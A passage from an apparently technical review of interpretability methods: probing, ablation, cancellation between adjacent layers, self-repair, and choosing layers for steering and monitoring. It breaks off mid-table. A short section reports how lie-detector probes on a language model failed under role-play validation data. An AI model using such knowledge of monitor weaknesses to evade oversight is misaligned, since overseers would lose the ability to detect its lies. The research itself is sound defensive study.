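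A fixed rule for what counts as a split also helps. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses a test from earlier work on words' first letters. The test finds the feature that best detects a letter and counts a split if adding more features raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. Running the same test on the same words at both layers lets the counts be compared.

A high-scoring automatic description is not enough to show that a feature reflects what a model learned in training. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights. Most of the stable features disappeared, but automatic descriptions of the remaining features could still score well.

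### What ablation adds

Two features can be active on the same tokens because one causes the other or because both respond to the same input. To tell these apart, Balcells and colleagues set one feature's activation to zero and rebuilt the stream from the other features. They added back the original reconstruction error, so that only that feature was missing, and ran the next layer. Features that were more similar by any of the four measures generally had larger effects on each other, but the relationship was weak, especially for Jaccard similarity.

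Some of this effect would occur even if the layer did nothing, because the residual stream carries a feature's contribution a·d forward, where a is its activation and d its direction. Zeroing that feature directly lowers the score of a next-layer feature with encoder direction e by a·(e·d). Ablation will therefore confirm nearly every link between features with similar directions. Subtracting a·(e·d) from the total change leaves the part that comes from the layer's response.

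Features in a TopK dictionary compete for a limited number of places, so one can disappear after an ablation just because another narrowly overtook it. In five pairs of public dictionaries for small Pythia models, Li found that zeroing one feature changed which features were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. Features that became active or inactive accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in activations, compared with 5% in a ReLU dictionary, where features don't compete in this way. Comparing the encoder's scores before it selects the top k avoids mistaking these changes in which features are active for large effects.

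Ablation can also miss a real link if a backup feature takes over. Balcells and colleagues removed only one feature at a time and acknowledge this limitation. To test a suspected split, researchers should remove the general feature and any closely related features at the same layer, both separately and together. If the specific features at the next layer still fire at full strength after the joint removal, they probably did not come from the general feature.

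## Telling whether a later layer has overwritten a state

Suppose a probe reads a state almost perfectly at layer 10 but does no better than chance at layer 20, at the same token position. A layer in between may have overwritten the state. But the probe would also fail if the state were now encoded in a different direction, or if much larger content obscured it. The model may also still hold the state at another position. Four tests narrow down the cause.

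1. Train a new probe at layer 20. If it beats its controls, the state is still readable at this position. Either its direction has rotated or the old probe's threshold no longer fits. In the second case, the old probe's area under the ROC curve stays high.
2. Train probes at later positions in layer 20. If one succeeds, attention has probably copied the state there.
3. Measure how much the stream at layer 20 still varies with the state along the old direction. If it varies as much as at layer 10, later layers have diluted the state without removing it.
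4. If that variation has gone, find the layers whose contributions cancelled it, and try a small nonlinear probe. If this fails too, later layers have overwritten the state at this position, at least in any form these probes can read.

Success in the second test helps to judge whether the loss at the source matters. *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of vision-language models, set the residual stream at all image tokens to zero, one layer at a time. Doing so was catastrophic in early layers, but after layer 12 it had a negligible effect on the coherence of the model's text. By then, other positions had probably received the necessary image information, although coherent text can still be wrong about the picture. The test doesn't explain why the old probe failed. Attention leaves the original in place when it copies a state, so something else must have changed at the source.

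One method's failure to read a state is weak evidence that the state is absent. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that in Gemma-2-2B, a nonlinear probe detected one family of concepts with a score above 0.9 at layer 5, while the logit lens's accuracy stayed at zero until layer 18.

### Dilution or cancellation

The residual stream can grow so much with depth that it dilutes a state and makes it look overwritten. Ferrando and colleagues discuss several language models in which this growth was exponential.

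Suppose the stream has two dimensions, one along the state's direction u and one for everything else. At layer 10 its value is (3b, 4), where b is +1 or −1. The subsequent layers up to 20 add (0, 36) in one model and (−2.7b, 0) in another.

| Stream | Along u | Everything else | Length | Along u after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 10 | 3b | 4 | 5 | 0.6b |
| Layer 20 after dilution | 3b | 40 | 40.1 | 0.075b |
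| Layer 20 after cancellation | 0.3b | 4 | 4.01 | 0.075b |

The two vectors at layer 20 point in exactly the same direction, because one is ten times the other. After normalisation they are identical, so a probe on the normalised stream can't distinguish them. The difference is visible only before normalisation. Let μ+(l) and μ−(l) be the mean stream vectors for the two values of the state, and let

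K(l) = ½·u·(μ+(l) − μ−(l))

Let k(l) be the same quantity computed from layer l's contribution instead of the whole stream. Because the stream is a sum,

K(20) = K(10) + k(11) + … + k(20)

In the diluted stream, every k(l) is zero. In the other stream, the k(l) values add up to −2.7, so cancellation has removed 90% of the state, and the individual values show which layers removed it. Here u should be the normalised difference of class means at layer 10, not a probe's weight vector.

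In this example, a probe on the diluted stream before normalisation would still work, because the added content is perpendicular to u. In a real model, some of that content also varies along u, and the old probe fails once this variation is much larger than the variation due to the state. A new probe may still work by finding a direction with less of the unrelated variation, which would look like a rotation in the first test. K(l) is therefore worth computing even when a new probe works. A true rotation also lowers K(l), because a layer that moves the state from u to u′ has to cancel it along u. So a negative k(l) is evidence of overwriting only if new probes also fail.

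### Adjacent layers partly cancel each other

Ferrando and colleagues cite an example of overwriting in a small transformer, where several attention heads removed what a first-layer head had written. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) give evidence that large models do something similar all the time. They computed the cosine between the contributions of every pair of layers at the same token and averaged it over about 100,000 tokens.

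In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the contributions of adjacent layers pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2 and some pairs reaching −0.4. This opposition was strongest in the first two thirds of each model. Layers further apart mostly wrote in perpendicular or similar directions. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern. The researchers suggest this may be because those models use dropout, which switches off random parts of the model during training.

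They compared these values with two null models. For random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of −0.1 would be more than six standard deviations below zero. This overstates how unusual −0.1 is, because in the layers where the effect is strongest, 500 to 800 dimensions account for 80% of the variance in a layer's contributions. The second null model therefore pairs one layer's contribution at one token with the next layer's contribution at a different token. These cosines had a mean of −0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.033, so −0.1 is about three standard deviations below the mean. The near-zero mean also suggests that the negative values don't arise simply because the two layers' average outputs point in opposite directions, since that would make the cosines negative for mismatched tokens too.

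The effect develops during pretraining, so the architecture alone does not produce it. In OLMo 7B, Patrawala and colleagues found no consistent sign of it after 5% of training. After 21%, or about half a trillion tokens, it had appeared between layers in the middle of the model, and it later strengthened and spread. Within layers, the MLPs do most of the cancelling. Their outputs opposed those of the preceding MLP and the preceding attention, while attention outputs in different layers tended to agree.

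The researchers counted a correction whenever the cosine between adjacent contributions was below −0.1. In texts written by Llama 3.1 8B, a line break had 12.4 corrections on average and the word "sustainability" had 7.6. The researchers suggest that tokens whose meaning depends on context need more correction. Consistent with this, every 1,000 tokens of additional context in long documents came with about one more correction. But "Jul" and "Today", which had some of the highest counts, fit this explanation less well. Each occurred exactly 100 times, with the same number of corrections every time, so they evidently come from a fixed header that opens each of the 100 conversations, where there is hardly any context.

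### How much a cosine of −0.2 removes

Let a be one layer's contribution and b the next layer's, both of length one, with a·b = −0.2. The part of b that lies along a is −0.2a, so the second layer removes a fifth of the first layer's contribution and leaves 0.8a. The rest of b is perpendicular to a and has length √(1 − 0.04) ≈ 0.98, so nearly all of what the second layer adds leaves the first layer's contribution unchanged.

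If the lengths differ, the share removed is

−cos(a, b) · ‖b‖ / ‖a‖

With the same cosine, a second contribution twice as long removes 40%, and one half as long removes 10%.

The 20% figure is an average over everything in a. The next layer might shrink every feature by 20%, or it might completely cancel features that make up 20% of a's squared length and leave the others unchanged. A researcher following one state needs to know which happened, because the state would be nearly intact in the first case and could be gone in the second. The researcher can tell these cases apart with k(l) but not with the cosine.

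### What the next layer responds to

Two layers could oppose each other just because both respond to the same earlier content. To test this, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the first layer's contribution, a, changing the second layer's input from x + a to x + (1 + α)·a. They then measured the cosine between a and the second layer's new contribution. As α rose from −1 to 1, the cosine fell roughly linearly, so the second layer does respond to a. When they removed a entirely (α = −1), the cosine became positive, most strongly in early layers, which means the second layer wrote some of the missing content itself. The opposition began to weaken when α exceeded 2, which makes a more than three times its normal size.

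The test would be more informative with a control that adds other vectors of the same length. Without one, we can't tell whether the second layer opposes the previous layer's contribution in particular or most changes to its input.

The Jacobian J of the layer's contribution with respect to its input gives some support to this broader reading. For a small change Δ, the layer responds with J·Δ, and it opposes the change if Δ·(J·Δ) is negative. The sign depends only on the symmetric part of the matrix,

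S = ½(J + Jᵀ)

If Δ lies along an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue λ, the layer multiplies its component along that direction by 1 + λ. An eigenvalue of −1 means the layer cancels this component completely, 0 means it leaves the component unchanged, and 0.5 means it increases the component by half. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues were negative, so the layer counteracts small changes along most of these directions.

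The opposition is uneven, however. Patrawala and colleagues took 50 cases with a correction and 50 without, and examined the 50 eigenvectors along which a was largest in each case. The eigenvalues clustered near −1 and near 0.5 in cases with a correction, and around 0 in the others. The second layer thus seems to cancel some parts of a and strengthen others. The researchers propose that one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context, but did not test this.

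The 50 directions account for only a little over 15% of a's variance. The Jacobian was also accurate to about 5% only when a changed by no more than a tenth, and removing a whole feature can change a by much more.

An eigenvalue of −1 does not show that the information is gone either. The rest of J, its antisymmetric part, always writes perpendicular to Δ, so the layer could remove the content from the old direction and write it along a new one, which would be a rotation. This is a real possibility because Oskin found that the corresponding matrix in small transformers was almost as asymmetric as a random one. Training new probes on the second layer's output would show how often cancelled content survives in another direction.

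### An erasing half and a reinforcing half

Csordás and colleagues found that each layer's contribution in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B opposed the whole stream. The cosine between the contribution and the stream changed sign abruptly around the middle, and layers in the second half mostly reinforced what was there. From about the same depth, the contributions were also much smaller relative to the stream, except in the last few layers.

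Comparing a layer's contribution with the whole stream is different from comparing it with the previous layer's contribution. Suppose two adjacent layers each make a contribution a tenth as long as the stream. If the second layer cancels a fifth of the first's contribution and nothing else, the cosine between the second's contribution and the whole stream is only −0.02. Substantial correction between adjacent layers can therefore have almost no effect on the comparison with the stream. Comparing adjacent layers, however, would not detect a layer that erases much older content.

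Csordás and colleagues note two limits to interpreting a negative cosine as erasure. Models probably represent many features along overlapping directions, so the cosine does not separate them cleanly. And if a layer erases old features while writing new ones, the cosine does not reflect the new ones. Most of their results come from only 10 maths problems in the GSM8K dataset.

They also skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the contribution c(l) of each later layer changed:

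‖c(l) − c′(l)‖ / ‖c(l)‖

Here c′(l) is the contribution after the skip. Skipping a layer in the second half changed later contributions much less than skipping one in the first half, although the late layers were about as important for the output. In a second version, they skipped the layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect at later ones. Layers in the second half then had almost no effect, apart from a few at the very top. These small values are fairly convincing because each is the largest change over all tokens and prompts.

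If a state disappears from an earlier token in the second half of this model's layers, later tokens are probably little affected, because most of the information they use from earlier tokens comes from the first half. The state may still matter for the prediction made at its own position.

### Self-repair

Researchers call it self-repair when later components make up for part of the loss caused by an ablation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated one attention layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter model, using 1,209 factual prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer, and late MLPs that normally lowered the answer's logit lowered it less. When they ablated middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, which researchers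 had earlier suggested teaches models to cope with missing parts.

McGrath and colleagues describe two simple ways that removing a component could leave the output unchanged. One component writes x, which normally equals an input u. A later component writes f, and the output is x + f.

- With erasure, f = −x, so the output is always 0.
- With self-repair, f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise, so the output is u both in the intact run and after x is set to 0.

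This self-repair rule is a switch. A continuous rule, f = u − x, gives the same results in the intact run and after complete removal of the first component, so an experiment that only removes components can't distinguish the two rules. With the first component at half strength (x = u/2), the switch gives an output of 1.5u and the continuous rule gives u.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found self-repair after ablating single attention heads on ordinary text, in several model families. The amount varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's lost contribution. One of the two sources they identified is that later neurons stop erasing the head's output once the head is removed. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, the net effect is 0.3x. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response,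 so the logit falls by only 0.3x and the model appears to have repaired 0.7x.

The other source of self-repair is the final normalisation. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining logits rise. If the ratio of old to new length is 1.02, a logit of 15 gains 0.3. Averaged over many layers, this made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, though Rushing and Nanda consider that figure only a rough indication. They thought self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

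Self-repair also occurs in transformers that process tables of data. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) skipped, repeated or swapped layers and read out a prediction after each remaining layer. Performance often dropped right after the change and then recovered, but in TabPFN(2.5) it typically did not recover from changes to early layers.

### A fixed response or a backup

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair does have a single explanation. They had four language models judge statements as true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They then changed the signal in these neurons gradually. A dose λ of 1 is the intact run, 0 removes the difference between true and false statements, and −1 gives the neurons their values for the opposite statement. The contribution E of a later unit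 to the right answer followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γ·λ

Suppose a unit has own = 1 and γ = −2. It contributes −1 in the intact run and +1 once the signal is gone. Its contribution changes from opposing the answer to supporting it, even though the unit follows the same rule in both runs.

Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero, and the slope was negative in 52. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ±0.5 with a median error of 9% of each unit's range, which is evidence against a switch-like response. Ahmad and colleagues selected the units because their outputs favour or suppress words about truth, so the proportion of negative slopes may differ in other units. The response levelled off beyond a dose of −1, so the lines describe the response only within the range of values that occur naturally.

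In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) divided the repair into three parts that add up to the total. They used prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary", and removed the attention heads that copy the right name to the end of the prompt. The total repair is the loss of these heads' direct contribution minus the actual fall in the output. Part of it comes from heads that normally suppress the favoured name doing so less (release), part from all other components changing their contributions (backup), and part from changes in the final normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, removing ten heads led to 0.97 logits of repair, with 0.32 from release, 0.51 from backup and about 0.14 from normalisation.

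The balance changes with size. Gupta and colleagues compared Pythia models at the point where the removed heads had contributed 0.5 logits.

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression in the intact run | about 1.1 logits | 0.2 logits |
| Share of the loss offset by release | about 73% | just over 10% |
| Change in the output | +0.05 logits | −0.38 logits |

The large model had little suppression to release, so most of the damage reached the output. Model size can therefore affect how much an ablation underestimates a component's importance.

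The backup part may not be a separate mechanism. The imagined unit with a slope of −2 would count as backup in this scheme if it lay outside the suppressing heads. Ahmad and colleagues found that, on the same kind of prompt in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads their intervention could affect followed a line with a negative slope. Reducing the copying heads' output in steps in GPT-2 XL and the Pythia models would show whether the backup response also follows a straight line there.

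### Why injected changes fade

Later layers can also undo a change that a researcher makes. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read short stories and rate their emotions from 0 to 10. They steered the model by adding the weights of a linear probe to the residual stream. Steering at a single layer raised the probes' reading for happiness, but the effect disappeared within a few layers and the ratings did not change. When they steered layers 7 to 14 together, the effect lasted to the output. They attribute the fading to self-repair.

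Steering eight layers can also make a total change up to eight times as large as steering one, so the comparison needs a control that makes a change of that size at a single layer. When Bigelow and colleagues steered with the difference of class means instead of the probe's weights, steering at one layer was effective. The fading may therefore be due more to the probe's weights, which need not match the direction the model uses, than to a general tendency of later layers to undo changes.

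*Subliminal Clocks* (2026) describes similar fading in diffusion language models, which produce text by refining all of it over many steps. At layer 6, the researchers shifted the model's internal estimate of which step it was on. By the final layers, probes gave almost the same reading as in an undisturbed run, but shifts towards extreme values left a lasting difference. Similarly, Patrawala and colleagues found that the opposition between adjacent layers weakened when they made a contribution very large.

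After a vector is added, probe readings can return to normal for the same reasons that an old probe fails on a natural state. The residual stream may grow and dilute the vector, or later layers may cancel it. If each layer removed a fifth of what was left, about a third would remain after five layers and about a ninth after ten. But Patrawala and colleagues found that mainly the next layer opposes the added vector, so their result alone doesn't predict such a steady decline.

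The change may also have rotated out of the probe's direction. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained a separate steering vector for each layer and tracked the shift that an early vector caused in later layers. The shift soon became nearly perpendicular to the later layers' own steering vectors, so a probe aligned with those vectors would miss it. In the story experiment, the ratings also stayed the same, so a rotation that preserved the change's effect on the output can't explain that result.

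Some added vectors last much longer. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* added a steering vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one. The subtraction should push the model the other way if the layers in between had already cancelled the vector, and should leave the effect in place if they had converted it into another form. In all 14 cases, the subtraction eliminated the task-specific effect unless it came late, from about layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama. The original vector was therefore still needed through much of the model. However, the study ran this test only on vectors with a clear steering effect, which would have excluded any that faded quickly.

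### Whether correction and repair are one mechanism

In the scaling experiment by Patrawala and colleagues, the cosine changed along a roughly straight line, from strong opposition when they doubled a contribution to support when they removed it. Ahmad and colleagues' equation predicts this pattern for a unit with a negative slope. The match suggests that an ablation exposes a response that is present in every normal run.

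To produce the support, the layer must also write some of the same content from another source, the "own" term in the equation. If it only cancelled a fifth of whatever it received, it would have nothing to cancel once the contribution was gone, and the cosine would be about zero instead of positive. Patrawala and colleagues caution that the compensation may come from separate self-repair mechanisms, and that complete removal puts the model in a state it never reaches in normal use.

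Self-repair evidently doesn't require adjacent layers to oppose each other in general. The best evidence comes from GPT-2. Its adjacent layers do not systematically oppose each other, yet Gupta and colleagues found substantial repair in GPT-2 XL. However, the cosine averages over the whole vector, while the repair experiments measure only the direction that separates two answers. GPT-2's layers could oppose each other along that direction without affecting the average much.

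Erasure and self-repair most plausibly overlap when a later layer erases a state in the normal run but stops doing so once that state is removed. The loss of this erasure is one source of self-repair. The effect of the final normalisation is separate because it doesn't require any layer to change its output in response.

A researcher could test this directly in one model by scaling one state's component at a single layer, in small steps from zero to twice its normal size, and recording k(l) at every later layer. If k(l) follows the same straight line below and above the normal size, a single response accounts for both correction and repair. A bend near the normal size would suggest a mechanism that acts only when some or all of the component is missing.

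## Choosing layers for monitoring and for steering

Monitoring requires a layer where the state can be read reliably, while steering requires one where later layers still use the state. Probing every layer takes one ordinary run of the model per prompt, but testing an intervention takes a new run for each combination of layer and strength. Researchers therefore often steer at the layer where their probe works best. Findings on how well this works differ between studies.

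### Reading and steering an emotion

In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested the shortcut on three models that take text, audio and images. Their main model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. They collected 375 texts, recordings and pictures, each expressing one of five emotions. They trained probes to recognise the emotion in recordings or pictures, then tested the probes on the texts. Average accuracy was highest at the last layer, 27.

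The steering vector for a layer was the difference between its average activations for emotional and neutral inputs, with the two directions along which the data varied most removed. This vector was scaled to 12% of the residual stream's norm and added to the stream. A separate classifier then scored the emotion of the model's output. The steering effect is the rise in the classifier's average probability for the intended emotion.

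The full sweep covered every layer with three emotions, two strengths, five random seeds and 20 prompts, for a total of 16,800 texts. Steering worked best at layer 18 for joy (+0.194), layer 17 for anger (+0.079) and layer 20 for sadness (+0.040). Steering the first six or last three layers had almost no effect. The table compares the probe's best layer with the best layer for steering overall, with relative depth in brackets.

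| Model | Layers | Best for the probe | Best for steering | Correlation of the two curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 28 | 27 (1.00) | 20 (0.74) | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) | 0.36 |

Wang and colleagues decided in advance to count the two curves as dissociated if their correlation was below 0.30 or their peaks were at least five layers apart. All three models met only the second criterion. Two layers picked at random from 28 are at least five apart 70% of the time, so a peak that shifts because of noise will usually meet this criterion.

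In Qwen, the probe had already reached 95% of its maximum accuracy at layer 20, where steering peaked. A looser version of Jiang's rule, which takes the earliest layer close to the maximum, would have picked the best steering layer. The seven-layer gap between the two peaks comes from using the probe's exact maximum when its accuracy hardly rises near the end.

The paper calls the steering band, from 0.48 to 0.74, an architectural invariant. But three peaks placed at random would fall within a range that narrow about 17% of the time. MiniCPM, the model with the reverse order, barely responded to steering. Adding the joy direction at four of its layers had an effect of +0.022 (95% interval −0.064 to 0.122), compared with +0.415 in Phi-4, so MiniCPM's steering peak may be mostly noise. If so, only two models support a common band, and their peaks are at opposite ends of it.

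Wang and colleagues also propose a formula in which steering needs both a readable state and enough remaining layers:

effect(l) ∝ max(0, P(l) − θ) · max(0, L − l − τ)

Here P(l) is the probe's accuracy and L is the last layer. Each model has its own fitted values of θ and τ. The predicted peak was exact for Qwen, one layer off for Phi-4 and nine layers off for MiniCPM. The two close predictions are weak evidence because each used two fitted numbers to predict one peak, but the idea is plausible.

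### What the 26-fold gap compares

The paper's main result is that steering in the middle-to-late layers is about 26 times as strong as steering at the probe's best layer. This figure comes from a smaller experiment that tested joy on 30 prompts.

| Layers steered | Change in joy | 95% interval | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | +0.549 | 0.393 to 0.693 | −0.098 |
| 18 only | +0.152 | −0.004 to 0.313 | −0.067 |
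| 27 only | +0.021 | −0.078 to 0.128 | +0.019 |

The 26-fold gap is between the first and last rows, which differ in both the position and the number of steered layers. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to position, because moving a single injection from layer 27 to layer 18 increased the effect sevenfold. But that move added only 0.131, whereas going from one layer to four added 0.397, three quarters of the total difference. As in Bigelow and colleagues' experiment, steering several layers also made the total change larger, and a change made at a single layer may fade before it reaches the output.

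The intervals for the two single layers overlap, and the one for layer 18 includes zero. The ratio is also unstable because the effect in its denominator is so close to zero. Subtracting each row's random control first would raise the ratio from 26 to more than 300.

The full sweep is better evidence because it has 100 texts per layer for each emotion and strength. Its best effect for joy was 0.194, while steering in the last three layers had almost no effect. So the last layer is a poor place to steer joy in Qwen, even though the probe works best there. The four-layer effect also appeared when GPT-5.5 judged the texts from 150 prompts, although it was smaller (+0.246, compared with −0.007 for a random direction). Steering four late layers at the same strength would separate the effect of the layers' position from the effect of their number.

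### When readability finds a good steering layer

Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, got much better results from the shortcut. They steered three models towards five behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination, and ranked the layers by

d′ = |mean(P+) − mean(P−)| / √(½(var P+ + var P−))

where P+ and P− are the positions of the two classes along the difference of means. Unlike Henry's separation score, d′ counts only the spread along the direction that the researchers will add.

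A full search over 22 layers and five strengths needed 110 steered runs per behaviour (one run covers the whole set of prompts). Steering only at the layer with the highest d′ needed five runs and achieved a median of 83% of the best layer's improvement on multiple-choice questions. Trying the three layers with the highest d′ needed 15 runs and achieved 97%. It would be useful to compare these results with steering at a random or middle layer, since many layers may work once the strength is right.

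For free text, the result depended on which tokens went into the direction. Averaging over all tokens of the training responses gave 89% for the top layer and 100% for the top three, while using only the last token gave 33% and 90%. One of the clear misses was hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions, where steering at the top layer raised the score from 0.36 to 0.48, while the best layer reached 0.80.

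The disagreement with Wang and colleagues may come partly from what each study measured. Hundia and colleagues measured separation along the steering direction, while Wang and colleagues measured how well a probe transferred from sounds and pictures to text. A classifier's accuracy can also be too high at every layer to help rank them. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, a logistic probe was over 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, but steering in the early layers had no effect.

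The logit lens was a better guide in that study. For four of five kinds of prompt, steering at the layer where the lens's top prediction was most often right achieved at least 99.7% of the best possible effect. For geography prompts, it achieved 0.1%. The best layers for steering were 22 to 24 (numbered from 0 to 25), far later than Wang and colleagues' band. Steering in this study only had to raise the probability of one next word, which a late layer can do directly. Changing the mood of a whole text may require more layers after the steered one.

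How closely steering benefit tracks probe accuracy across layers can vary even within one study. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) steered speech-recognition models to reduce errors for particular groups of speakers. For speakers' sex in Whisper, the correlation between the two was 0.004, with probe accuracy peaking at layer 9 and steering benefit at layer 23. For age in HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64, and the peaks were at layers 13 and 12 respectively. Probe accuracy is therefore useful for shortlisting layers, but only steering can show which one works.

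### Where a fact is and where to edit it

The same question arose earlier for editing a model's weights. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to decide which MLP layers to edit with ROME, their method for replacing a fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this choice on 652 facts that GPT-J recalls correctly, comparing the tracing effect at a layer with the success of an edit there for each fact. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's usual layer, and close to zero at most others. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

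ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Most of the variance must therefore lie between the last layer and the rest, so the 94.7% doesn't mean that editors must choose their layer carefully. Success that close to the maximum also left little for tracing to explain, but this can't be the only reason tracing explained so little. Across four editing methods and four other versions of the task, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points to the variance explained, even though the layer explained far less in some of these cases. Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing finds where the model carries a fact, while an edit at another layer can override it.

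Later studies found a closer match between tracing and editing success in some models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.98 across the layers of LLaDA, but only 0.33 in Dream. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) also found better edits where tracing effects were larger. These comparisons use layer averages, while Hase and colleagues compared individual facts. Tracing could therefore help choose a layer for a whole model without showing which layer is best for a particular fact.

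A successful edit is also weak evidence that the model stores the information at the edited location. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) used probes to choose 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads to edit so that its answers would be more truthful. With ordinary steering, these heads worked much better than random ones. But when the paper optimized the edit for each set of heads, random sets often did as well as the probe-selected one. It also edited 24 randomly picked heads one at a time. Five of these edits were as effective as fine-tuning the whole model, and none of those five heads had high probe accuracy.

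### The same method in other models

A layer that works in one model may not work in another. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. Two of the methods compress several solved examples of a task into one vector that should make the model perform the task without the examples. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, and a task vector is the residual stream from a prompt with examples.

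The researchers tried each vector at every layer. The table shows the share of model and task combinations that reached a given fraction of the accuracy achieved with five examples in the prompt.

| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | At least 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, full search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
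| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The best layer varied widely between models and between tasks, and some models did not respond at any layer. Even these figures are optimistic, as Da Silva and colleagues acknowledge, because they scored every setting on the same 50 test words and kept the best score. For function vectors, they tried eight strengths and eight numbers of heads at every layer, or 2,048 combinations in a 32-layer model.

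A third method, DoLa, compares the predictions of an early layer and the last one to make answers more factual. It raised one accuracy score on the TruthfulQA test from 0.26 to 0.32 in the original Llama 7B, but left Llama 3 8B at 0.32. DoLa is based on the idea that the right answer gains probability gradually across the layers, but in the models Da Silva and colleagues examined, right and wrong answers began to gain probability at the same layer.

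### A readable variable that did not change choices

People tend to take more risk after a loss that is still open, such as a share that has fallen but that they have not sold, than after one they have settled. Walsh and Barkett (2026) looked for this "realization effect" in Gemma 3 4B in *Representation Without Control*. From 756 pairs of prompts, they computed a direction at layer 18 that separates settled from open outcomes. It ordered 91.1% of new pairs correctly, and 80.6% of the pairs that asked the model for a risky choice.

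They then steered along this direction at the last token of 648 prompts that asked for a bet between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level between 1 and 5. The median change was zero for both answers at all five non-zero steering strengths. The average bet rose by 7 to 15 francs whichever way they steered. Pairs that lay further apart along the direction also did not differ more in their bets (a correlation of 0.07).

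This null result covers one direction at one layer and one position. Walsh and Barkett propose sweeping layers 14 to 22 and steering at all positions. They also measure steering strength as raw vector length, which makes it hard to judge how large the steps were. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, scale each direction so that a strength of 1 moves the average of one class exactly onto the average of the other. Swapping whole activation vectors between paired prompts would show whether anything at the tested layer and position affects the bet.

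A change in a probe's reading can't replace a measurement of behaviour. In one of Bourrel and colleagues' experiments, steering raised the share of male speakers whom the next layer's probe classified as female from 8% to 99.87%, but the speech recogniser's word error rate rose only from 36.76% to 36.88%.

### Choosing a layer for a monitor

The best layer for monitoring is the one where the probe works best on inputs like those it will be used on. Bajwa and Poesio chose the probe's layer by cross-validation on the training data, then tested the probe on other datasets. They chose layers for steering separately, and the best one was sometimes much earlier than the best layer for detection.

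A layer chosen using validation data that differ too much from real use can be a bad one. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) first used the standard procedure, which gave layers 4 and 5 of Llama 3.3 70B for two of the probes, then used role-play examples to choose layers 22 and 36 instead. Changing the layer can't fix a probe that has learned the wrong variable, and the later layers were not reliably better. At layer 36, one probe's five scores (areas under the ROC curve) ranged from 0.000 to 0.956, so it ranked every example the wrong way round in one test and nearly all correctly in another.

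The last layer is a common default, but often a poor one. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) found that, on its harder data, the last layer was never the best for detecting social bias in GPT-2 Small and BERT. The best layer scored 0.9 to 6.0 points higher and was often layer 1 or 2. The paper attributes this to the evidence of bias being mostly in particular words, so an early probe may only be detecting those words. Henry's depth-matched control also gives no reason to wait for the layer where a direction settles.

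A monitor meant to warn of what the model is about to do should be accurate, and it should also read from a position and layer where patching still changes the output.

### A measurement plan for 32 layers

Suppose a researcher has a 32-layer model and 200 pairs of prompts that differ in one binary state, such as whether a statement is true. The researcher examines two positions, the end of the statement and the last token of the prompt, and splits the pairs by topic, with 100 for the layer search and 100 for the final test.

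The model runs once on each of the 400 prompts without any patching. These runs provide the vectors for patching and the data for the probes at all 32 layers. Cross-validation on the search pairs then shows how well the probes perform across layers at each position, and these results determine which layer the monitor uses.

In the coarse sweep, the researcher patches after every fourth layer from 4 to 32, swaps each pair in both directions, then repeats the swaps with an unrelated donor as a control. Suppose recovery at the end of the statement falls between layers 12 and 16, while recovery at the last token rises between layers 16 and 20. The fine sweep then needs to cover only layers 13 to 15 at the end of the statement and 17 to 19 at the last token. The final test repeats the patches at the two layers on either side of each change.

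| Step | Pairs | Calculation | Patched runs |
|---|---|---|---|
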